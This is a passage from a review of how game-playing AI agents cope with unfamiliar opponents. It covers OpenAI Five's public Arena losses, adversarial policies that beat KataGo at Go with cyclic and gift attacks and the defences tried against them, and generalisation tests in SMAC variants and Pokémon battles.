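Two games were too few to show whether OG would have found a weakness in Five with more time. OpenAI already knew of such weaknesses in its earlier program for one-against-one Dota 2. At a public event in 2017, people played that program more than 1,000 times, trying to beat it any way they could. OpenAI says one successful trick was creep pulling, in which the player repeatedly lured newly arrived enemy creeps into a chase until dozens were following. The program responded poorly because its training had included nothing like this.

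To find out whether Five was exploitable too, OpenAI ran a public event called Arena from 18 to 21 April 2019. Berner and colleagues report that Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%) against 3,193 teams. These wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some of them right after hero selection. Excluding abandoned games, Five won 99.0%.

The players knew they were facing Five and could play it repeatedly, like the professionals who later played 20 games each against ROA-Star. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that Five did not learn during the event, so every team met the same version. Vice's *We Will Win* quotes the Swedish player Wagamama, who wrote that "the bots are locked" while the humans were still learning. Players collected Five's weaknesses on Reddit and in chat groups.

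Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first win came after 459 games, and that teams with at least one win still lost about three-quarters of their games. One team won ten games, so the other 28 shared 32 wins, and at least 24 of them won only once.

The ten wins were consecutive, and ONE Esports reports that the team used one consistent method. The team relied on split-pushing, which means attacking buildings in separate lanes while avoiding fights between the full teams. Its players also killed Five's creeps before they could reach the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when the attacker has no creeps nearby, so Five's heroes could do little even when they reached the base. The players used invisibility, which Five handled badly, to attack buildings and escape. They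 also bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the towers in front of Five's Ancient had fallen, the players could destroy the Ancient quickly, and Five was slow to return to defend it.

A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team must have been a strong favourite by the time its run began, even though Five beat almost everyone else. Five still relied heavily on large group battles, which gave it little advantage over a team like this one that avoided them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Vice that winning teams built up resources gradually and never gave Five a fair fight. He also said that some of the weaknesses they exploited came from the hand-written rules.

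But the method was hard to copy. When Vice published its article during the event, Five had lost nine of 1,932 games, and nobody had yet beaten it twice in a row. Over the whole event, it lost 23 of 5,315 games outside the ten-game streak. Both loss rates are between 0.4% and 0.5%, so sharing what they had learned didn't noticeably help the other teams, unless weaker players were joining as the event went on. The winning players also had an average rating of 6,500, according to GamesBeat, when about 5,000 is enough to be in the top 5%. Brockman concluded that no one had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. That seems right, but a counter-strategy can be hard to carry out and still be reliable, as it was for the team that won ten games in a row even though Five won 99.4% of its games overall.

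Five could not have learned much from these defeats through its normal training. At 45 minutes each, all 7,257 games would total about 227 days of play, which its training system generated in around four minutes. It generated as much play as the 42 defeats contained in about a second. OpenAI also did not retrain Five against the split-pushing method, because it retired Five from competition and ended the training run on 22 April.

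### Surgery and changes to the rules

Valve, which makes Dota 2, regularly releases new versions of the game that can add items or change parts of the map and what heroes' abilities do. OpenAI also kept changing its own system, by giving the network new information or letting it control something that a hand-written rule had controlled. Many of these changes alter the number of inputs or outputs, so the old weights no longer fit. Retraining from scratch each time would have taken too long, so OpenAI developed a set of methods called surgery, which adapt a trained network to the changes so that training can continue. It used surgery more than twenty times in ten months.

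Suppose OpenAI wants to tell the network how long it will be until the next group of neutral monsters appears. Part of the network multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights W to get y = Wx. Surgery adds a column of zeros to the table for the new input. Whatever the timer shows, it is multiplied by zero, so y is the same as before. If the timer turns out to be useful, later training moves the new weights away from zero. In general, the aim is that

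π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s))

for every game state s, where E and Ê turn the state into the old and new inputs, and π and π̂ are the old and new policies.

This equation is the clearest reason not to count surgery as adaptation during play. Successful surgery leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, so any improvement under the new conditions comes from the retraining that follows.

Exact equality isn't always possible. When OpenAI doubled the size of the LSTM, it had to give the new weights random values small enough not to noticeably weaken the agent. When Valve changed the game's rules, OpenAI often just continued training in the new version, where the old policy played well enough to improve smoothly. So Five carried some of its skill over to slightly different rules before retraining.

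Larger changes were riskier. Dota 2 players can pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately, which is called buyback. A hand-written rule originally decided when Five would buy back. When OpenAI gave the network full control of this decision in one step, the network made it badly. The agent then adjusted the rest of its strategy to a game in which teammates and opponents wasted their buybacks, and became weaker overall. OpenAI therefore introduced such changes in a small share of training games and slowly raised the share to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, the developers went back and tried again more slowly.

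The last major version change came eight days before the match against OG. Five was ready in time, but its developers had also simplified the task by removing the hero Lich from the 18 that Five could play, because an earlier version of the game had changed his abilities too much. In a Reddit discussion opened by team member nadipity during Arena, a developer explained that they could not easily leave Five open to the public, because its understanding would fall a little further behind with each new version.

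Repeated surgery had also evidently left Five well short of what the same training method could achieve. After the OG match, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch under the final rules. Berner and colleagues report that this took two months and about a fifth of Five's computation, and that Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of Five. Starting from scratch caused a problem with one item, the Divine Rapier, which made the new agents worse when they learned to use it from the beginning. Five had met that item only late in its training and had not suffered in the same way. Rerun came from the same kind of self-play as Five, so its record doesn't show that it would have stopped the split-pushing team.

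### Changing the hero in Honor of Kings

OpenAI's Arena tested new opponents but no new heroes, since both sides had to use the 17 that Five had been trained on. *Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested unfamiliar heroes. Honor of Kings is a team battle game from the Chinese company Tencent, but the paper uses a version with one hero on each side. Each side can use any of 20 heroes, so there are 400 possible match-ups.

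Researchers trained a policy to play the Honor of Kings hero Diaochan against another Diaochan, controlled by a program with hand-written rules that plays about as well as a beginner. After training, the policy won 90% of its games in this match-up. The researchers then froze the policy and changed one thing at a time, playing 98 games in each new match-up.

In the first experiment, the policy still controlled Diaochan, but the program opposing it played a different hero. Wei and colleagues report that the win rate fell dramatically, and was zero against two heroes, Peiqinhu and Shangguanwaner. The map, the goal and the agent's own abilities had not changed, and the opponent was still a beginner-level program. If the policy had learned general skills, it should have kept some of its advantage. It had apparently learned something much narrower, closer to a set of responses to one hero's attacks.

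The second experiment kept Diaochan as the opponent and gave the policy a different hero to control. Performance again fell sharply, and the win rate was again zero with Peiqinhu and Shangguanwaner. This drop is less surprising than the first, because the same network output now triggers a different ability, with a different range and effect. The frozen policy kept choosing actions that had made sense for Diaochan, whereas a person would notice the change within seconds and start to experiment.

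Wei and colleagues tried two remedies. In multi-task training, one policy practised five match-ups instead of one. To prepare for new opponents, it controlled Diaochan against five heroes, and to prepare for controlling new heroes, it played each of those five against Diaochan. In distillation, a single network learned to imitate five policies that had each trained on one of the match-ups. They then tested both kinds of policy on all 20 heroes, 15 of which had not appeared in training.

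Both remedies raised the win rate across the test match-ups, in some cases to nearly 100%. One of these was against Buzhihuowu, but that hero was among the five in training, so the result shows successful practice rather than generalisation. The gains on the other 15 heroes are better evidence that varied training helps with unfamiliar opponents, but they were uneven. Although Wei and colleagues describe an improvement in every match-up, they also say that the constant zeros for Peiqinhu and Shangguanwaner made it hard to compare the methods. Some match-ups may be harder than others for any player, which would explain part of the differences between heroes.

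OpenAI's experience with Dota 2 suggests that adding heroes slows early training only a little, but that reaching top-level play with them is harder. In a small experiment, agents trained with 80 heroes initially improved only about 20% more slowly than agents trained with 17. But when OpenAI tried to extend Five itself to 25 heroes, its play with the new ones reached only about the level of the top 5% of players after several weeks of training. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional standard before the match against OG, so OpenAI left the new heroes out.

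## Go programs and the adversaries trained to beat them

Researchers tested KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, by training an adversary, an agent built only to beat one frozen policy. The adversary won over 97% of its games. Because KataGo's developer then tried to repair the weakness and the researchers attacked again, this is the most thorough test of a superhuman self-play agent against opponents trained to beat it. AlphaStar, ROA-Star and OpenAI Five all played people who tried hard to beat them, but their developers did not report training a new opponent against the finished agent.

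A loss in Go also has fewer possible explanations than a loss in StarCraft. Both players see the whole board, so poor scouting can't be the cause. KataGo searches ahead before each move, which gives it a chance to find a trap that its network missed at first.

### KataGo's network and search

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on a grid of 19×19 points. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty. If a group surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, the opponent can't fill both at once, so the group is safe. A safe group is alive, and a group that can't escape capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

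David Wu introduced KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). The paper's neural network receives 18 yes-or-no facts about each point, such as whether a stone there has one, two or three liberties, and ten numbers about the game as a whole. Its two main outputs are a probability for each possible next move, from the policy head, and an estimate of the chance of winning, from the value head. KataGo learned by playing itself, without a league or exploiters.

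During a game, KataGo uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations. The search starts from the current position, follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not examined, and asks the network to evaluate that position. It then updates the average value of every move along the line. One round of this process is a visit. At each step down the line, programs of this kind usually choose the move with the highest

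Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value found after that move so far, P is the probability from the policy head, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected. With c = 1, an untried move with a probability of 10% has a bonus of 0.1 after a single visit to the position. An untried move with a probability of 0.1% needs 10,000 visits to get the same bonus.

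Search can therefore correct many of the network's errors, but it relies on the same network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the position at the end of each line of play. It also models the opponent as choosing moves much as KataGo would.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search and was already superhuman with more than 128 visits per move.

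### Training an adversary against a frozen network

Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their adversary used the same kind of network and search as KataGo, with two main changes. It learned only from its own moves in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. And when its search reached KataGo's turn, it took the reply from KataGo's policy head instead of its own, so it could find moves that KataGo in particular would answer badly.

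The adversary started with random weights and at first lost almost every game. It could still learn from these defeats because its network was also trained to predict details such as which player would own each point at the end. Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved, much as AlphaStar's main exploiters trained against older main agents. Unlike those exploiters, the adversary was not penalised for departing from human play, was never reset, and had a fixed final target.

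The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it had already won, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. After KataGo's final move, its value head estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%. The adversary won 99.9% of these games after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo.

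Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. They trained a second adversary against the patched version, using just under 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it found a different way to win. This method did not rely on passing and worked just as well against KataGo without the patch.

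### How the cyclic attack works

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then captures it. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which KataGo had Black and used 1,600 visits per move. The adversary played badly from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small square group in one quarter of the board, which a good player would consider dead. KataGo surrounded it with a chain of stones that formed a closed loop.

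At move 74 the adversary started to surround the ring from outside. This took more than 100 moves, and KataGo could have rescued the ring at almost any point. Even a person who had been playing for a few months might have found the necessary moves. KataGo didn't play them, and after move 189 it had lost the ring and the game. In games like this, KataGo's network usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence until very late, often until one move before the capture.

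The adversary plays Go poorly. It gives away most of the board to set its trap, so an opponent who saves the ring is far ahead. A Go novice among the researchers beat it. They also let the public play it for a month on the Go server KGS, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies in these games, which put it at some disadvantage, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much. KataGo, one of the strongest players in the world, is therefore part of a non-transitive cycle in which it beats people, people beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

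The adversary's success also depended on which KataGo network it played. It beat the one it had trained against and one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but did much worse against an even earlier, weaker network. An expert who studied the games suggests that the earliest network didn't recognize the trap either, but made more defensive moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to save the group.

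### Search during play as a defence

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it remained vulnerable even with very large amounts of search. The adversary used only 600 visits per move in all of these games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure comes from 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so nobody could use that much search in an ordinary game.

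Search helps KataGo even in positions where the trap already exists. The adversary won less often as KataGo searched more, but that could have had other causes. The adversary predicted KataGo's replies as if it had no search, so its predictions became less accurate as KataGo searched more. KataGo might also have built fewer rings. To separate these effects, a Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten.

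However, these ten games came from an earlier stage of the adversary's training, when it had faced KataGo with at most 256 visits. Wang and colleagues later trained it against KataGo with as many as 131,072 visits, and it learned to set deeper traps. In a sample of games against heavy search, the capture came about eight moves after KataGo's decisive mistake, compared with about six in games against light search. A longer gap makes the capture harder for the search to reach, and until the search reaches it, KataGo relies on a value head that still rates the ring as safe. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, it chose a losing move in all five.

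An attacker could reach higher win rates than those in the table. In five games that the adversary lost to KataGo with a million visits, it had a winning position at some point but let KataGo escape. When Wang and colleagues made the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well as its policy head, it found the right move in all five. They did not use this method for the main results because it takes far more computation.

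### Other programs and an unaided human

The adversary also won some games against programs it had never trained against. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%), with both programs at superhuman settings. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting the moves of the program it had trained against, and even the best human players almost never beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. Timbers and colleagues had independently trained an adversary against a private copy of AlphaZero, and their adversary won 65% of games when AlphaZero used 800 visits.

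People could adapt the method to a new program better than the adversary could. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it from the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was run by someone outside the project and was then the strongest available on KGS. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, extra stones placed on the board at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. Other players have used cyclic attacks against several more programs.

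A person can learn the method and use it in different games, so it can't depend on one memorised sequence of moves. Like other frozen programs, JBXKata005 did not learn from its defeats.

### Training on attack positions

In December 2022, Wu began to repair KataGo by starting 0.08% of the self-play games in its ongoing training from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as people found other kinds of ring. The repair worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network, even though the network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. It won 47% of games against the same May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different cyclic attack.

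*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested later versions of KataGo. The December 2023 network had more than twice as much training on attack positions, and the original adversary could no longer beat it. But a newly trained cyclic adversary won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

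A different adversary, which didn't use a ring, won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones in a shape where KataGo could normally capture one back immediately. But the adversary has arranged the game so that the recapture would recreate an earlier position, which the superko rule forbids. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life.

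In February 2024 Wu added positions from both of these attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic adversary, which used a larger, longer ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The 27% win rate against the December network came from a different adversary, so the higher figure does not show that the extra training made KataGo weaker.

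### Repeated attack and defence, and a new kind of network

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. This was closer to what AlphaStar's league did with its exploiters. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ability to play normal Go.

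In each round, KataGo learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had just practised against, and it stayed strong against the earlier ones. The researchers then trained the adversary one last time, against the finished network. This final adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although its training took only 26% as much computation as all of the finished network's training, including the part before the defence began.

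They also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. It again used a cyclic attack, and won 81% of games against the finished network at 512 visits with less than 5% of that network's total training computation. But it won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and more training didn't help. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at that level of search. The nine rounds had therefore made attacks trained with little computation much less effective, but only when KataGo used plenty of search.

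For the third defence, the researchers replaced the type of neural network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and connecting opposite sides of a large ring takes many layers. A vision transformer can directly combine information from any two points on the board. Tseng and colleagues trained one entirely on games it played against itself and estimate that, at 32,768 visits, it was about as strong as the best humans. It won two of three games against professionals.

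The original adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer had not practised on attack positions, so the first win rate was low because the old attack transferred poorly, not because the transformer had learned a defence.

| Defence | Original adversary's win rate | Newly trained adversary's win rate |
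|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | 0% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent at most | 42% at 65,536 visits; another won 81% at 512 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

All three programs would have looked nearly safe if they had been tested only against the original adversary. Such tests, like AlphaStar's games against its own past versions, mostly measure how well a program has retained what it learned against earlier opponents.

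The cyclic attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, but a person who has learned to defend against one can defend against the others with little extra effort. KataGo did not gain this general skill from training on examples. It learned to handle the rings it had seen in training, but each new adversary found another kind that it still misjudged.

Covering the whole class in this way would require a very large number of examples, which take a lot of computation to find. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a full defence might still be possible with a large enough collection of attacks, if researchers can find ways to produce them with less computation or get KataGo to learn more from each one. They also suggest training with a population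 of agents, as in policy-space response oracles, or updating the program while someone is attacking it.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu, who posts online as lightvector, believes the network has learned a faulty way to judge whether a group is safe. In *Ars Technica article about go*, he describes a method that starts anywhere on a group and follows its stones in every direction, adding up the liberties and eyes until it runs out of stones. If the total is high enough, the network treats the group as alive. This gives the right answer on a chain with ends, but a large ring has no ends, so the count keeps circling and includes the same liberties several times. A ring with four liberties could look as if it had eight or twelve.

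Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring shape itself causes the error. They compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, a change that broke the ring but barely affected the score or the best move. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. They also found that a few groups of numbers in the network's 26th layer differed strongly between the two positions, while earlier layers showed no such pattern. Training on attack positions changed some of the same numbers. These experiments locate the mistake quite precisely, but they don't prove that the network counts liberties the way Wu describes, and he calls his account an oversimplification.

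A lack of suitable training positions would explain why the faulty method survived. Wu estimates that it gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of natural games, and a ring is often alive anyway. Training therefore put little pressure on KataGo to learn a harder method that also works for rings. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the three defences, Wu adds that fights around rings vary widely. A ring may have a large eye, a small one or none, the group inside may be alive or dead, and each group may have any number of liberties. Self-play covers ordinary fights well, but what KataGo learns from them carries over poorly to rings.

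This also fits the results of the defences, where adding examples fixed the positions most like those examples but not others. The gift attack seems to have a similar cause, even though it involves no ring. Its shape appears fairly often in normal games, where it is harmless, and the superko rule almost never affects the best move. KataGo's developer found that the network made the same predictions in these positions whichever version of the superko rule was in force. Extra search defeats the gift attack more easily than it defeats a cyclic attack because the gift attack takes only two or three moves.

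The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the type of network matters less than Wu and others had suspected, but it may still make some difference. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. They tested it from 24 positions in which the original adversary had already set up a ring, playing each one 30 times. The adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70% of these games and the mixed network in 24%. The mixed network also predicted more accurately who would end up owning the points around a ring. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and every defence so far has looked much better before a new adversary was trained against it than afterwards.

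A shortage of examples of large rings explains more of the evidence than self-play does, though self-play can cause that shortage. Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play once convolution had been ruled out as the sole cause, because an agent that only plays an equal copy of itself has little reason to explore strange positions. But Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks without self-play, on a million games between strong human players, where large rings are also rare. The convolutional network still fell for the trap most of the time.

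Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* includes circular groups among the things that are still difficult for Go programs. KataGo switched to a transformer design for its strongest networks around the end of July 2026. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained adversary.

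### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul by playing good Go. He had Black and a handicap of two stones, worth about 18 points. Shin had said that nobody can beat such a program without a handicap, and he had never before beaten a similarly strong one even with two stones. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts thought a human might need six.

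In the first game, an unusual early move by KataGo surprised Shin. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin thought the move was about a one-point mistake, but that it made his month of preparation useless. He later misjudged a fight and resigned.

He recovered between games and, two days later, steered the second game into a long, well-known opening sequence that settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* explains that this left KataGo fewer ways to complicate the game and catch up. Shin won by 4.5 points. In the third game he avoided complicated fights, built up secure territory and won by 11.5. KataGo also opened the third game differently, but programs of this kind normally play a match with frozen weights, so the change doesn't show that it had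 learned from its defeat.

The conditions helped Shin too. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo searched about 26,000 variations in those 20 seconds. That is a superhuman amount, but if a variation is roughly one visit, the May 2024 network searched more than twice as much when it lost most of its games to a cyclic adversary.

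Shin thought KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", because it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. This is plausible, since its search evaluates moves against replies about as good as the ones it would play itself. A risky move that works only if the opponent makes a mistake therefore scores badly, even when a tired human might well make that mistake.

Shin's result and Pelrine's measure very different things. Shin needed a two-stone advantage to win two of three games against KataGo, and he said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with that advantage. Pelrine, who is far weaker at ordinary Go, gave a KataGo-based program nine stones and won. Pelrine's opponent, unlike Shin's, dated from before KataGo's extensive training on attack positions. Nobody has reported how well a person could do with a cyclic attack against the version Shin played.

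## Small experiments with changed opponents

Few researchers have the resources to retrain AlphaStar or KataGo with different opponents. A battle between a dozen simulated soldiers or a round of an old fighting game takes very little computing, so researchers can train the same kind of agent many times against different opponents and compare the results. Most of these agents play well below professional level, so they may have weaknesses that stronger agents don't share.

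### StarCraft battles that agents can win blind

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), usually called SMAC, is a set of small battles in StarCraft II with no bases and nothing to build. A separate agent controls each soldier in one army and sees only the area around that soldier. The other army follows a script. The agents win if they kill every enemy before time runs out. They have to learn techniques such as focus fire, in which several soldiers shoot the same enemy until it dies, and kiting, in which a soldier draws enemies into a chase while staying out of their reach.

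SMAC became a standard test, and within a few years the best methods were winning nearly every game on most of its 14 maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much the agents needed to see. They trained agents with two common methods, MAPPO and QMIX, but told each agent only which soldier it controlled and how many steps had passed. The agents could not react to the battle, so they could only learn which actions to take at each step.

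On several maps, including one where each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots (soldiers who fight at close range), blind MAPPO agents won as often as agents that could see. On others they did worse but still won many games. This suggests that winning on these maps didn't require a response to the enemy. There were only four maps where neither method produced a good blind policy.

Blind play works because each map starts with the same units in the same places, and the enemy's plan never changes. *SMAClite* (2023) reports that changing the computer opponent's difficulty setting on three maps had no effect on how the enemy soldiers behaved. The researchers then removed the computer opponent from the game. They concluded that the soldiers were following a single order, stored in the map file, to advance to a certain point and attack whatever they met.

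A near-perfect record in SMAC is therefore no evidence that an agent reacts to its opponent, even within a game. Ellis and colleagues' replacement, SMACv2, changes the armies and starting positions every game, so agents have to act on what they observe instead of repeating a memorised sequence. Existing methods performed poorly on many of the new maps. But the enemy's strategy stays the same, so SMACv2 doesn't test agents against new strategies.

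### Changing the way the enemy fights

*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, 2024) introduced a version of SMAC with less predictable enemies. According to *MARPO* (2025), which uses it to evaluate a new training method, the main additions are a mixture of scripted strategies, random switching between them, and a way for two learning teams to play each other. Deng also tested trained agents against strategies they had not faced and reported that the agents' skills were difficult to transfer.

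*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon et al., 2026) measured this difficulty in SMAX, a fast imitation of SMAC in which the enemy's behaviour is easy to change. MAPPO and QMIX agents that trained against the standard enemy beat it almost every time, but their win rates fell sharply when it fought differently.

The obvious remedy is to train against several kinds of enemy. Kim and colleagues wrote 63 enemy strategies and varied the starting distance between the armies, which gave 189 versions of each battle. They trained agents on some versions and tested them on others. The table gives average win rates over five battles for MAPPO and for the researchers' own method, LEICA.

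| Versions in training | Held-out versions | MAPPO, familiar | MAPPO, held-out | LEICA, familiar | LEICA, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75.7% | 66.5% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 5 | 53.7% | 19.7% | 76.1% | 55.1% |
| 30 | 10 | 53.5% | 17.2% | 63.5% | 33.9% |

The numbers may have fallen for reasons other than variety making MAPPO worse at handling unfamiliar enemies. Every agent trained for 10 million steps, so an agent with 30 versions had about a tenth as much practice on each as an agent with three. The held-out versions also differed from row to row, and some sets may have been harder. The comparison within a row is more informative. Even after training on 30 versions, MAPPO won only about a third as often on new versions as on familiar ones.

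LEICA does better by rewarding agents for actions that affect what the enemy does next. A soldier can't control the enemy directly, but by stepping back it may draw attackers away from its teammates. LEICA learns to predict such responses and gives each agent an extra reward of

r = Σ wⱼ Δⱼ.

Here Δⱼ measures how much the agent's action changes feature j of the battle, such as a soldier's position, compared with the actions it would usually take. The weight wⱼ is larger if that feature strongly influences the enemy's later behaviour or the team's expected reward. In one battle, the largest weights were on the positions of the agents' own soldiers early in training and later shifted towards the enemy's health. The method raised win rates on held-out versions at every scale, but with 30 training versions it still lost about two-thirds of those games.

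A more general way to make agents robust is to train them against the worst disturbance an imagined adversary could cause. Kim and colleagues tried this by disturbing actions during training. The better of their two methods won 15.3% of games on held-out versions, averaged over all three scales, compared with 34.5% for ordinary MAPPO. Training with disturbed actions evidently did not prepare agents well for an enemy with a different plan.

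Scripted opponents vary only in ways a programmer thought of. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead lets learning algorithms control both armies. In its paired mode, two teams train against each other. In its mixed mode, one team learns while its opponent for each game comes from a fixed pool of eight trained policies and the game's built-in program. In tests of eight algorithms on ten battles, the best algorithm's average win rate in the mixed mode reached 80%. In the paired mode, win rates rose and fell as each side adjusted to the other, and no algorithm was best in every battle.

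The researchers then tested whether this training helped against other opponents by playing agents from both modes against agents that had trained only against the built-in program. The agents that had trained against learned opponents won more often, and those from the paired mode did slightly better than those from the mixed mode. They also used a wider range of joint actions.

This supports training against varied opponents, but the test was fairly easy. The opposing agents had trained against a single script, so they may have been unusually easy to beat. Some policies in the mixed pool had probably trained the same way, which would have made these opponents more familiar. The small advantage of paired training might also come from its length, since Li, Zhang and colleagues ran it for 10 million steps and mixed training for 2 million. In a separate test against the built-in program, they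 compared mixed training with training against that program alone. Mixed training often found a winning strategy sooner, but the program was in the mixed pool, so it was not a held-out opponent.

### One Pokémon team or thirty

The more situations an agent trains on, the less it can practise each one in a fixed amount of training. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this trade-off in the battle format used at Pokémon's official championships. Each player brings a team of six creatures, picks four of them after seeing the opponent's team, and has two on the field at a time. Both players choose their moves at the same time, and chance affects the results. The researchers estimate that about 10¹³⁹ teams are possible. A plan that suits one team can be useless with another, because one team may depend on controlling the weather and another on slowing the opponent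 down.

The strongest agents began by imitating human players. Angliss and colleagues collected more than 330,000 recorded battles and trained a network on the choices of players above a minimum rating. They then improved it with reinforcement learning, using self-play, fictitious play or double oracle. They repeated this with 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams, using the same number of training steps, and took the highest-rated agent for each number of teams.

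These agents played 100 games against one another using only teams that both had practised with, and another 100 using four teams that none of them had trained with.

| Match | Familiar teams | Unfamiliar teams |
|---|---|---|
| One-team agent against three-team agent | 79–21 | 55–45 |
| One-team agent against ten-team agent | 83–17 | 34–66 |
| One-team agent against thirty-team agent | 92–8 | 33–67 |
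| Ten-team agent against thirty-team agent | 60–40 | 55–45 |

The one-team agent beat the thirty-team agent in 92% of games with the team they had both practised, but lost 67% of games with unfamiliar teams. The same algorithm produced both agents, so the difference probably comes from the teams they trained with. If the training system draws each side's team at random from 30, both sides get that shared team about once in 900 games, whereas the one-team agent played that battle in every game. The thirty-team agent could still learn things that apply to many pairings, such as which types of attack work against which creatures. This general knowledge was more useful with unfamiliar teams, where the one-team agent's specialised practice no longer applied.

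However, training on thirty teams was not clearly better than training on ten. The ten-team agent won 55 of 100 games against the thirty-team agent with unfamiliar teams, a result that chance could explain. Adding teams may help less and less while continuing to reduce the practice an agent gets with each one. The thirty-team agent may also have needed more training to make use of what it had seen. Four test teams are too few to settle this.

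Playing well with unfamiliar teams did not protect the thirty-team agent from an opponent that could practise against it. The researchers trained a new exploiter against each of the four agents, starting from the network that imitated people. After 3 million steps, each exploiter won approximately 100% of its games. This measure takes the exploiter's best result over the pairings of teams, so an agent that plays thirty teams has more chances to lose.

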